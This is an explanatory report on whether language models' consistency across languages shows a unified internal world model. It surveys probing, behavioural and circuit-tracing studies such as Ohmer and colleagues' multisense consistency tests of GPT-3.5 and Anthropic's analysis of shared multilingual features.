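# Does cross-lingual consistency show that language models have a unified world model?

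## The question and the terms it uses

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a language model gives equivalent answers to the same question asked in different languages, whether or not the answers are right. A language model is a program that learns to continue text. Most widely used models can do so in many languages, but their answers can differ between languages. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models written descriptions of household scenes in eight languages and asked where things were. On one set of yes-or-no questions about rotation, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% in English and between 0 and 3% in most of the other languages. Random guessing would score about 50%, so scores near zero suggest that the model either gave the same wrong answer almost every time or failed to answer in the required form. Pan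 and colleagues attribute the English score to pattern matching specific to English rather than to a skill the model could apply in other languages.

The description in that test contains everything the model needs, so a missing fact can't explain why its answers vary. Answers about the wider world vary too. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that the spread of answers from four larger open models shifted with the language of the question. The test took ten samples for each fact at each of two randomness settings.

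Does such a difference count against the claim that the model understands the question? If the answers had agreed, would that have counted in favor of a single model of the world behind all the languages? These are separate questions and can have different answers. A model might fail in Thai only because it reads Thai badly, and it might succeed in both English and Thai because its training data contained the same sentence in each language and it memorized both versions.

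### One network, many languages

Developers usually make a multilingual model by pooling text from many languages and training one network to predict missing or upcoming pieces of it. *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) describes an early example, Multilingual BERT, which learned from separate bodies of text in 104 languages, joined together. With this procedure, developers don't tell the network which sentences are translations of each other.

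The pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a whole word or a fragment, and uncommon names usually break into several. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that 97% of the names in two large sets of places and historical figures took more than one token in the model Pythia, with a median of three. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers using the surrounding tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal representations, and the last layer converts them into a prediction. English and Dutch words for the same thing often enter as different tokens, so if the network treats them alike, it has to give them similar representations in some layer. This seems to happen in the middle layers. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*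 (2025) cites work that found features for shared concepts there and language-specific features in the early and late layers.

Many models learn mostly from English, and von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) note in *PolyFact* that such models hold much knowledge that they often fail to express in other languages. Some facts also appear in only one language. A Bulgarian local paper may report who runs the town waterworks, for example, and perhaps no one ever writes it down in Thai. To answer correctly in Thai, a model would need cross-lingual transfer, which means using in one language a fact that it met in training only in another. Famous facts appear in so many languages that a correct answer in each is little evidence of transfer.

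### What counts as a world model

In this report, a world model is an internal representation of the world that a system uses to produce its answers, as opposed to a store of word patterns. For example, in Chris_Leong's 2023 LessWrong discussion *What evidence is there of LLM's containing world models?*, jacob_cannell pointed out that a model could memorize which country lies south of Chad, or it could store approximate coordinates for every country and work the answer out. Storing coordinates would take less space once there are many such questions. ChristianKl replied that this explains why a model might develop a map but does not prove that any particular model uses one.

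Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", make the idea precise. Let *W* be the world and *α* the process that turns it into the network's input. The earlier layers, *f*₁, turn the input into an internal state *Z*, and the later layers turn *Z* into an output. Then *Z* contains a world model *M* if some simple function *g* reads *M* off the internal state, and the result matches a simple description *φ* of the world itself:

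*φ* = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ *α*

For a robot vacuum cleaner, *W* is the living room, *α* is the camera, and *M* might be the robot's position on a floor plan. This definition alone is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none could compute it directly from the output. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of what the network does, which researchers can test by altering the world model and observing the output. It is "local" if all of this holds for only some states of the world. Li and colleagues speculate that researchers can hope to find only local models in general-purpose systems. If so, it would not be very surprising to find a world model that works for prompts in English but not in Thai.

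Some definitions of a world model depend on a model's behavior rather than its internal representations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a model as recovering the world if it produces exactly the sequences that the world permits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) specifies a set of possible states and a rule assigning each input to one of them, then examines how a model behaves as it adapts to new tasks. Li and colleagues object to purely behavioral criteria because a lookup table could play perfect tic-tac-toe, and it seems unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. Cross-lingual consistency is a behavioral measure, so this objection applies to it too.

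Calling a world model *unified* is a stronger claim. It means that the language model uses a single representation of a fact in every language and for every task that depends on that fact.

### Boards, maps and taxi rides

The best-known evidence for world models comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. They then trained probes, simple programs that try to predict something from a network's internal state, and these recovered the state of the board. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, when the researchers edited the model's internal representation of the board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board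 but not on the real one. This result is more important than the probing because it shows that the model uses the information the probes recovered.

But those probes were nonlinear, and a flexible enough probe might have computed the board itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe suffices if it classifies discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) later measured how much of the board a probe could recover from the moves alone. Using who placed each disc and ignoring every flip gives 81% accuracy in the mine-or-theirs encoding, compared with 99% for the linear probe on the model, so the model does represent the flips. In the black-or-white encoding, the linear probe scores only 74%, below the 80% from disc placement alone. *Revisiting the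 Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the finding to seven language models, which learned similar features of the board. Caution is still warranted because *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites work describing the original model's board representation as fragmented, and Li and colleagues accept that the network also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

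Hua and colleagues invented several vocabularies for the same Othello moves, trained one model on games in all of them, and tested whether a probe trained on one language could read the board from another. With two languages that shared no tokens, the probe got 47 to 53% of the squares right, close to the 46% that Garg gives as chance for the ordinary game. With four shared tokens, the figure rose to 97%. When the model learned twenty languages, they fell into clusters, with good alignment within each cluster and poor alignment between clusters. The model therefore did not reliably converge on one representation of the board, even though every language described the same game. Natural languages share names and numerals, which may have the same effect as the shared tokens, so the result probably understates how well real languages align.

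For real language models, the standard evidence is geographical. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and fitted linear probes to the internal states. The probes explained 88 to 91% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Similar probes explained 79 to 84% of the variance in historical figures' years of death. Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the model might represent only which country a place is in, and that the probe might then learn where the countries are. When they held out whole countries, the probes still put these in roughly the right relative position, though not the right absolute one. They called this weak evidence that the model represents space.

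Two reanalyses from 2026 weaken the finding but don't overturn it. Garg found that fragments of a place name's spelling explain 61% of the variance in world coordinates. The probes do clearly better, except for places within New York City. Barenholtz used a tougher comparison, fixed word vectors, which are based only on which words appear near each other. These explain 50 to 59% of the variance, and most of Llama-2's advantage over them comes from getting the country right. Within countries, Llama-2's ordering of places from south to north correlates only modestly with the true order (0.35), and a map should do better. Barenholtz notes that these results don't show that language models lack internal models of the world.

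The main evidence against a unified world model comes from Vafa and colleagues, who trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, but the street map reconstructed from their output contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The researchers' "compression" test checks whether a model allows the same continuations for two routes that end at the same corner and have the same destination, as it should. Even a model trained on random walks failed in about half the cases. For a model trained on shortest paths, replacing one turn in a hundred with the legal turn it rated least likely cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%. GPT-4 showed the same incoherence on logic puzzles, solving every fully specified case but doing poorly on the compression test.

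Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model and found an accurate map. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, including the 94 that failed, the internal state placed both routes at the correct corner. The errors arose later, on long rides that were still far from their destination. Training had almost never included such rides, and on them the signal for the current position weakened and similar corners interfered with it. Strengthening that signal removed much of the model's tendency to make illegal moves.

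Two routes to one corner are much like two languages for one fact. In the taxi model, mismatched outputs coexisted with a single good map, so mismatched answers in English and Thai could coexist with a single store of facts, though the taxi model can't show whether they do. Most of these experiments don't compare languages. The place probes used English names, and the taxi model uses only compass directions. The closest equivalent for natural languages is *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, a study of spatial puzzles by An, Yang and colleagues (2026). In one version of Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes recovered positions about equally well in English, Chinese and Arabic (40, 46 and 42% of the variance), yet An and colleagues conclude that the similar performance arose from distinct internal pathways.

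### Three grades of unity

Saying that a model has "one" world model can mean several things, which the capital of Canada can illustrate. A model has *shared concepts* if the same internal features represent Canada, and the idea of a capital, whether the prompt is in English or Dutch. It has *shared facts* if it uses a single stored link from Canada to Ottawa to name the capital in both languages. It has *shared use* if it draws the same inferences from that fact in both languages, so that a Dutch speaker who asks where to find the Canadian parliament gets as good an answer as an English speaker.

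Each grade is a stronger claim than the one before. A model could use the same features for "Canada" and "capital" in both languages and still have learned the link between them twice. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) offers some evidence for the middle grade. Facts about cities were in similar layers regardless of language, and blending the internal states for the English and Dutch versions of a fact did not change accuracy much. But similar layers could hold two copies of a fact as easily as one. A shared representation also does not guarantee shared use. In the Othello experiments, models with well-aligned board representations still did not transfer what they learned from further training in one language to another. They did so only when training was changed to have them predict moves in a single common vocabulary.

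Consistency is also different from accuracy. A model that names Toronto as Canada's capital in both English and Dutch makes a consistent error. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore counts only the claims that a model judges correctly in English, and measures how many of them it still judges correctly after translation.

Researchers and philosophers have drawn five different conclusions from how consistent models' answers are across languages. Some hold that a model whose answers change with the language does not understand the subject, and they test for this by asking the question again in the model's own translation (multisense consistency). Others think the model has one shared store of knowledge, which it reaches more easily from some languages than from others. Skeptics warn that matching answers can come from separate stores with the same contents. Others deny that understanding requires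 unity, since human beliefs may themselves be fragmented, or held in separate bodies of information that are active in some situations and not in others. Finally, some answers arguably ought to differ, because the language of a question can change what a good answer would be.

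## The case that different answers show a lack of understanding

A person fluent in French and English should give the same answer to the same question in either language. In *Separating form and meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) use this expectation to test whether a language model has a consistent world model. They argue that a model whose answers change with the language does not understand the matter as that person does. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) sets out the argument more fully and applies the test to more languages and tasks.

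### From the morning star to the bilingual colleague

The argument starts from a puzzle that the logician Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. "The morning star is the morning star" is trivial, but people can learn something new from "the morning star is the evening star", although both names stand for Venus. If a name's meaning were the thing it names, the two statements would be equally informative. Frege therefore separated an expression's *reference*, the thing it stands for, from its *sense*, the way it presents that thing.

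Ohmer and colleagues combine this with an idea they take from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of language lies in its effect on the world. The world then serves as an anchor to which many different expressions attach. A model that learns from text has no direct access to the anchor, but its answers may still reveal whether it has come to treat different expressions of one meaning alike. In steps, the argument runs:

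1. Different expressions can have the same meaning, because they can refer to the same thing or be true in the same circumstances.
2. Whoever understands two such expressions, and knows that they are equivalent, gives the same answer to a factual question in either wording.
3. A model that translates a question competently treats its translation as equivalent to the original.
4. GPT-3.5 translates competently, yet it often answers a question and its own translation differently, and random variation does not explain this.
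5. So GPT-3.5's understanding of these questions depends on their form.

Ohmer and colleagues mostly describe a "form-dependent" understanding that is far from human, and only occasionally a lack of genuine understanding, so their conclusion leaves room for some understanding. Their argument still bears directly on whether models have a unified world model, because a model that used a single representation of a fact for every language would give matching answers if nothing went wrong between that representation and the answer.

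Frege's example also shows why the second premise must require knowing that the expressions are equivalent. Someone who had never learned that the morning star and the evening star are one planet could understand both names and still give different answers about them, because they didn't know an astronomical fact. Ohmer and colleagues accept this, and they try to rule out such ignorance by having the model write the second version of each question itself.

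### How the test works

The test gives a model *M* a set of questions *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and proceeds in four steps:

1. The model answers each question, giving *r*ᵢ = *M*(*x*ᵢ).
2. It translates or paraphrases each question in response to a prompt *p*, giving *x*ᵢ\* = *M*(*p*, *x*ᵢ).
3. It answers its own version, giving *r*ᵢ\* = *M*(*x*ᵢ\*).
4. The researchers compare the two sets of answers.

The score, which they call multisense consistency, is the share of pairs that match:

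*C*(*R*, *R*\*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ\*)

Here *f* is 1 if the two answers count as the same and 0 if they don't. In multiple-choice tasks, answers count as the same if they pick the same option. For factual questions, the researchers drew up lists of equivalent names, so that "Berlin" in German matches "Berlino" in Italian. Two answers match if they are on the same list or, when neither is on any list, if they are identical.

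When a professional translates the question, mismatched answers might only mean that the model and the translator interpreted it differently. A translation by the model itself should have the same meaning as the original under the model's own interpretation. This method also needs no test sets in other languages, and a translation that the model produces anew each time can't have leaked into its training data.

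The score *C* can't exceed 1 minus the difference in accuracy between the two languages. For example, if a model gets 80% of questions right in one language and 60% in another, at least 20% must be right in one and wrong in the other, so its answers can match on at most 80%. If the model makes no mistakes in English, *C* equals its accuracy in the other language, so questions that it always gets right add no information beyond accuracy.

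### GPT-3.5 against its own translations

Both studies tested GPT-3.5, one of the leading models of 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. The first study tested it in English, German and Chinese on two standard tasks. PAWS-X asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning, and XNLI asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. When GPT-3.5 translated the English PAWS-X items itself, its answers to the translations matched its English answers on 84% of items for German and 76% for Chinese. On XNLI, the figures were 74% for German and 67% for Chinese. When it got the same English prompt twice, its answers matched on 99% of PAWS-X items and 98% of XNLI items.

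For the second study, Ohmer and colleagues used a later version of GPT-3.5 and had it translate English questions into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, as well as paraphrase them in English. They wrote five sets of simple factual questions:

- 500 sums with the numbers spelled out in words;
- the atomic numbers of 90 chemical elements, which the model had to give once from the element's symbol and once from its position in the periodic table;
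- Olympic medallists in the 100 meters (148 questions) and in downhill skiing (117);
- the birth years of 930 writers;
- the headquarters of 500 companies.

They added four benchmarks of language understanding. Two were the English versions of the earlier tasks. The others were COPA, which involves choosing the more plausible of two causes or effects, and Belebele, which tests reading comprehension. The table shows the percentage of matching answers. It omits the sums and the symbol questions, where English accuracy was nearly perfect.

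| Task | Same prompt twice | English paraphrase | German | Italian | Dutch | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements by position | 91.1 | 77.8 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 70.0 |
| 100-meter medallists | 90.5 | 82.4 | 80.4 | 75.7 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Downhill medallists | 88.9 | 61.5 | 76.9 | 70.1 | 64.1 | 59.8 |
| Writers' birth years | 87.1 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| Company headquarters | 97.4 | 91.2 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 84.8 |
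| PAWS | 95.2 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 67.9 |
| XNLI | 96.0 | 56.3 | 51.2 | 57.5 | 73.1 | 82.8 |
| COPA | 96.8 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 85.8 | 91.0 | 86.0 |
| Belebele | 97.1 | – | 84.7 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 83.3 |

In every test, answers matched less often when the prompt was translated or paraphrased than when it was repeated. Among the factual questions, those about downhill skiers had the lowest scores. Paraphrasing them in English cut the share of matching answers from 88.9% to 61.5%, mostly because GPT-3.5 named a different athlete, often one who had won another medal in the same race. The lowest score overall was for XNLI in German, where 51.2% of answers matched, compared with 96.0% when the prompt was repeated.

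### Guesses, bad translations and misread instructions

Repeating the prompt shows how much of the disagreement is due to chance. GPT-3.5's answers to an identical question matched 88.9% of the time, far more often than if it had been picking skiers at random. Ohmer and colleagues infer that in most cases one answer was clearly the most likely, but that the wording changed which one.

However, the model may have only modestly preferred its favorite answer. It ran at a temperature of 0.2, which makes the chance of each option proportional to the fifth power of its original probability and so favors the most likely answer. If the model prefers one skier over another by 60 to 40, it will name the first skier about 88% of the time, and two runs will match about 80% of the time. With a preference of 70 to 30, they will match 97% of the time. Modest preferences are therefore enough to produce a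 baseline of 88.9%, and a small change of wording could reverse them.

GPT-3.5 got only 38% of the downhill questions right in English, so many of its answers were probably weak guesses of this kind. Two different guesses about a ski race are poor evidence of two conflicting models of the world. But even when the researchers didn't require only a name or number, at most 1% of the model's responses were that it did not know the answer, except on the questions about writers.

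Bad translation is another possible cause, but the researchers controlled for it thoroughly. Native speakers checked the translated question templates and instructions and found them largely correct, though rather close to the English. For the benchmark texts, the researchers used an automatic measure of translation quality, which had almost no relation to whether the answers matched (correlations between −0.06 and 0.21). Keeping only the best translations changed the scores by less than three percentage points. When the researchers replaced the model's translations with the benchmarks' own, the share of matching answers fell in six of seven cases, by up to 5.2 points. Ohmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the model treats its own translations as slightly closer in meaning. The model's translations may also be more literal and so preserve more of the cues in the English wording.

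In the 2023 study, Ohmer and colleagues also read through all the mismatches between English and German, 329 for PAWS-X and 664 for XNLI. They looked for ambiguous sentences, poor translations and pairs of sentences that had become identical in German. They found no such explanation for 78% of the PAWS-X cases and 86% of the XNLI cases.

A further control tested the instruction and the sentences separately. When GPT-3.5 translated only the XNLI instruction into German, 57.9% of its answers matched. When it translated only the sentences, 88.5% did. Most of the fall to 51.2% therefore comes from how the model interpreted a single German instruction, rather than from how it understood thousands of German sentences. On Belebele, where the instruction is simple, translating the passages reduced matching more than translating the instruction did.

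Other details make XNLI a poor choice for the headline result. GPT-3.5 got only 43.7% of the English items right, when guessing would give 33%, and it did better in all four other languages. Its English paraphrase of the instruction began by asking whether the two sentences "are related", which is a different question. It scored highest in Swedish, which makes up only 0.7% of one large collection of web text, compared with 5.8% for German. If poor command of a language were the main cause, GPT-3.5 should have done worst in Swedish. Ohmer and colleagues suspect the task is unusually sensitive to the prompt, and they got much better results with an older version of GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4.

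### When the language matches the subject

Ohmer and colleagues regard one control as direct evidence for their view. Text about Dutch writers is presumably more common in Dutch than in Swedish. If a fact, once learned, were available in every language the model has mastered, this difference should not affect its answers. The questions about writers and companies cover the five languages' home countries equally, so the researchers could compare results when the language matched the country with results when it didn't. GPT-3.5 did relatively better when they matched, except on Italian writers. The effect was small but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). For Dutch writers, accuracy in Dutch was almost four points above the average for all the languages.

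The 2023 study's more vivid example is weaker evidence than it looks. One XNLI item pairs a sentence mentioning the "famed Jazz Bakery in Culver City" with the claim that Los Angeles has no famous jazz clubs. In English, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the sentences contradict each other. In German, it answered that the first implies the second. Ohmer and colleagues suggest that the model could locate Culver City in English but not in German, and call this powerful evidence. But someone who had no idea where Culver City is should say that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. GPT-3.5 answered "implies" for 62% of the German translations, though that was the correct answer for only a third, so a misread instruction would explain this case at least as well.

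In another example, GPT-3.5 used a fact in German that it did not use in English. Two sentences about a man named Stipsits differed only in that one placed his birthplace, Korneuburg, in Germany. GPT-3.5 judged them equivalent in English but not in German, where it pointed out that Korneuburg is in Austria.

These results show that the language of a question affects which facts the model uses. They don't show whether the model, when asked in English, lacked the fact about Korneuburg or had it and failed to use it. Only the second possibility is compatible with a unified world model.

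### Changing the language or just the words

Much of the apparent effect of language may be an effect of wording, since a translation changes every word. Rewording the downhill questions in English caused more mismatches than translating them into German, Italian or Dutch. On the other four factual tasks in the table, paraphrasing caused fewer mismatches than translation did on average, but the drop from the baseline was still about 60 to 85% as large as the drop from translation.

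This is compatible with Ohmer and colleagues' argument. They claim that the model's understanding depends on form, and an English paraphrase is a change of form. They also see a contrast with people in the results. They cite research which suggests that bilinguals treat translations as closer in meaning than synonyms, whereas GPT-3.5 tended to do the opposite. But inconsistency between English paraphrases weakens the idea that inconsistency between languages reveals a separate world model for each language. It would be unreasonable to conclude from the downhill results that GPT-3.5 has one world model for questions beginning "Who won" and another for requests beginning "Please provide the name".

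Models newer than GPT-3.5 are still sensitive to wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics and gave them to 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but the models often switched between right and wrong answers to the same question, with mismatch rates of more than 23% in the worst case. Researchers studying cross-lingual consistency can't tell how much of the effect they measure is due to language unless they also test paraphrases in the original language.

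The first premise holds for atomic numbers, but many words may have no exact equivalent in another language. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) describes a possible "steadfast" reaction to a charge of inconsistency, in which the chatbot denies that the two questions were of the same type. Ohmer and colleagues chose simple facts to leave little room for this reply.

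### Must whoever understands always find the answer?

People don't always use what they know when they answer a question, which undermines the premise that anyone who understands two equivalent questions will answer them alike. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's and would get this right if asked who built it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use this example, known as the Moses illusion, to argue that isolated failures don't prove that a capacity is absent, in people or in models.

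Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, how that knowledge shows in actual use. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) traces this distinction to Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt it to machines by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet some standard under ideal conditions. They point out that researchers readily say a model might succeed without competence, for example by memorizing answers, but seldom consider that it might fail despite having it. One of their human examples is a bilingual child who struggles with a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other interfere.

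Millière and Rathkopf list three things that can make a competent model fail, and each has a possible counterpart in the GPT-3.5 experiments. The first is an extra demand unrelated to the skill being tested. For example, some models assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", but do worse when asked which sentence is better. The long XNLI instruction may have been such a demand. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes a similar point about models that can't reply in the format a test requires but assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones.

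A model can also fail because it does too little computation. Models that write out intermediate steps can solve problems that they get wrong when they have to answer at once, and Ohmer and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to reply with only a number. That instruction may have contributed to their most uneven result, on sums with the numbers spelled out, where the model got 99.4% right in English, 45.2% in German and 19.2% in Swedish. Mistranslation can't explain most of the gap, because GPT-3.5 had translated both numbers correctly in 99.6% of the German sums and 81.0% of the Swedish ones.

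In a few cases the model ignored the instruction and wrote out the whole equation in Swedish. One reply was "784 + 94 = 878", where the English answer had been 778, and another was "733 + 163 = 896", where it had been 926. Both additions are correct, but each uses at least one wrong number. Misreading Swedish number words would explain these errors without assuming that the model has a separate, broken understanding of arithmetic in Swedish. Two examples aren't enough to establish what caused the other errors.

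The last cause is interference, in which one process inside the network disrupts another that works. Networks trained on a simple form of arithmetic can develop a general method and still give wrong answers for a time, because memorized answers compete with it. Similarly, the taxi model internally placed two routes at the same corner but treated them differently in its output.

A result in the 2023 study supports this reply. On German XNLI, GPT-3.5 got 48% of the items right, but it got 65% when it translated the instruction and sentences into English before answering. On Chinese PAWS-X, the same procedure raised accuracy from 60% to 68%. So for some of these questions, the model could reach a correct answer from the German or Chinese text by translating it first, but did not when it answered directly. Ohmer and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the model's understanding depends on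 language. It could equally mean that the model had the understanding but didn't use it when given the German instruction.

Not everyone accepts that models have a competence hidden behind their performance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that when models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". The worry behind this view is reasonable, because if defenders of a model can blame every failure on performance, no test could count against it. Blaming performance is credible only when there is separate evidence for it, such as the misread numbers or the improvement after translation. Ohmer and colleagues could not tell why the answer had changed in most of the mismatches they read by hand.

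### How far a failure should lower confidence

Grzankowski and colleagues compare arguments of this kind to a tutor's reasoning about a student who does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should start to wonder whether the student has memorized the answers. But the bad results justify only less confidence that the student understands arithmetic, and how much less depends on what else could explain them.

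Probability theory makes this precise. Let *U* be the hypothesis that the model has the understanding in question, and *D* the observation that its answers differ. Then

*P*(*U* | *D*) / *P*(not *U* | *D*) = [*P*(*D* | *U*) / *P*(*D* | not *U*)] × [*P*(*U*) / *P*(not *U*)]

Differing answers count against understanding only to the extent that a model that understands would be less likely to give them than one that doesn't. Weak guesses, sensitivity to wording and misread instructions make differing answers more likely even in a model that understands, so they bring the first fraction on the right closer to 1. Ohmer and colleagues' controls for translation quality lower it. For the downhill questions, the fraction is probably not far below 1. It should be lower for questions that the model answers confidently and correctly in one language but gets wrong in another, despite a good translation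 and a simple instruction.

The conclusion also depends on what *U* means. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that one has to say which features a capacity must have before deciding which failures count against it. They call this the specificity problem. If understanding a fact includes being able to state it in every language one speaks, GPT-3.5 plainly fell short, and calling its failures performance errors doesn't change that. If understanding means having a representation of the fact that can guide answers under good conditions, the scores don't settle whether GPT-3.5 understood. Ohmer and colleagues lean toward the first reading, since they set out to find necessary criteria for grasping meaning.

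They support this standard with studies of bilingual people, which suggest that the two languages share one store of meanings. But they did not put the same questions to bilinguals, so it is unclear what score a fluent person would get on 117 questions about Olympic skiers if forced to guess each time. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) compares how well three leading models and native speakers do in 12 languages, but does not measure how often one person's answers change between two languages.

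Consistent answers would be even weaker evidence for understanding than inconsistent answers are against it. Ohmer and colleagues concede that their experiments "can primarily provide negative evidence", because a perfectly consistent model might have learned each linguistic form separately, with no shared meaning behind them. They found signs of this in GPT-3.5, whose answers matched across languages more often when the English answer was right than when it was wrong, as one would expect if it had learned some correct answers independently in each language. They therefore recommend using the consistency score to supplement accuracy, and say that a model passing the test would raise the question of what human-level understanding is but not answer it.

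There appears to be no direct reply to Ohmer and colleagues, and no rerun of their full procedure on a newer model. The closest recent measurement is in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026), which sampled 32 answers per mathematics problem in each language from Qwen2.5-7B, the small open model that did so badly on rotation questions outside English. Training the model to answer consistently across languages greatly increased agreement both within and between languages, but agreement within a language remained higher. However, the within-language comparison repeated the same prompt, so it can't separate the effect of changing the language from the effect of changing the wording.

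## The case that one shared store of knowledge is unevenly accessed

GPT-3.5's gains from translating German questions into English could mean that it understood more than it could use in German. Some researchers explain inconsistent answers across languages in a similar way. They think a model holds one representation of each fact for all languages, but answers wrongly in some languages because it misreads the question or fails to put the answer into the right words. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, ask whether facts that a model can use in English but not in another language are "missing, or merely inaccessible".

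This view divides the model's work into three stages. If *q* is a question in language *l*, then

*answer* = *W*ₗ(*F*(*R*ₗ(*q*)))

Here *R*ₗ converts the question into an internal form common to all languages, *F* finds the answer, and *W*ₗ expresses it in language *l*. Since *F* is the same for every language, any difference between a model's English and Thai answers must come from *R*ₗ or *W*ₗ. Researchers can test this by examining the model's internal states. A question and its translation should produce similar states in the middle of the network, and when the final answer is wrong, the right one may still be present in those states.

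### The opposite of "small"

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the best-known evidence for shared processing. The company's researchers asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced how it arrived at the answer.

A single number inside a network rarely has a clear meaning, so the researchers worked with *features*, patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognizable, such as smallness or French text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a more interpretable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the network that process each token separately, then substitute it for those parts. They can then graph which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

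In all three languages, features for smallness and oppositeness activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and determined whether the answer was in English, French or Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence to remain in the simplified graph for every language, so some features mattered more in one language than in another.

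To check that these features caused the answer, the researchers swapped them for others:

- When they replaced the oppositeness features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.
- When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", again from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
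- When they replaced the features that track the language, it gave the same answer in a different language.

In the first swap, the new answer took over only when the researchers raised the synonym features to about four times their normal strength. Strengthening features this much could put the network into states it never enters on its own, but the threshold was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the model uses the same mechanism for all three.

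The researchers also compared whole paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They measured overlap as the number of features active on both versions divided by the number active on at least one. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, with the largest difference in the middle layers and the smallest at the beginning and end of the network. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share a script. Two models are too few to show that size caused the increase.

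The method's graphs also don't show when features act by changing which earlier words the network attends to. In the French example, the oppositeness features acted partly in this way.

### Other models and other mixtures of languages

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on the open model Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. Their 54 prompts asked for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Tens of neurons tracked the given word or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature, regardless of language. One neuron in layer 14 perfectly separated the temperature questions from those about size and speed. Hundreds of neurons tracked the language of the prompt and were most common in the final layers.

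However, Arora and colleagues found no single feature for oppositeness. In a test on the capitals of American states, their method did find an important neuron that was active on every prompt, so the missing feature does not reflect a general weakness of the method. Llama may spread oppositeness over many neurons, or handle it through attention. Or it may have learned "hot" and "cold" as one pair and "big" and "small" as another, with no general representation of opposites. The replication therefore supports shared concepts for size and temperature, but not the shared operation that the Claude study described.

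Models might share features across languages only because they learn mostly from English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They also trained one on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English at all. For each feature, they calculated the share *p*ₗ of its activity that occurred in each language, and from this a multilingual score:

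*H* = −Σ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ

After rescaling, *H* is 0 for a feature that is active in only one language and 1 for a feature that is equally active in all five. In the 12-layer models, average *H* was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so the sharing in the middle layers does not depend on English.

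The pattern was absent from the 4-layer models, which Harrasse and colleagues take as a sign that this kind of sharing needs a minimum model size. Those models also learned from simple stories rather than web text, so size may not be the only reason. The score measures whether a feature is active in several languages, not whether it means the same thing in each, so a feature that responded to commas would score highly.

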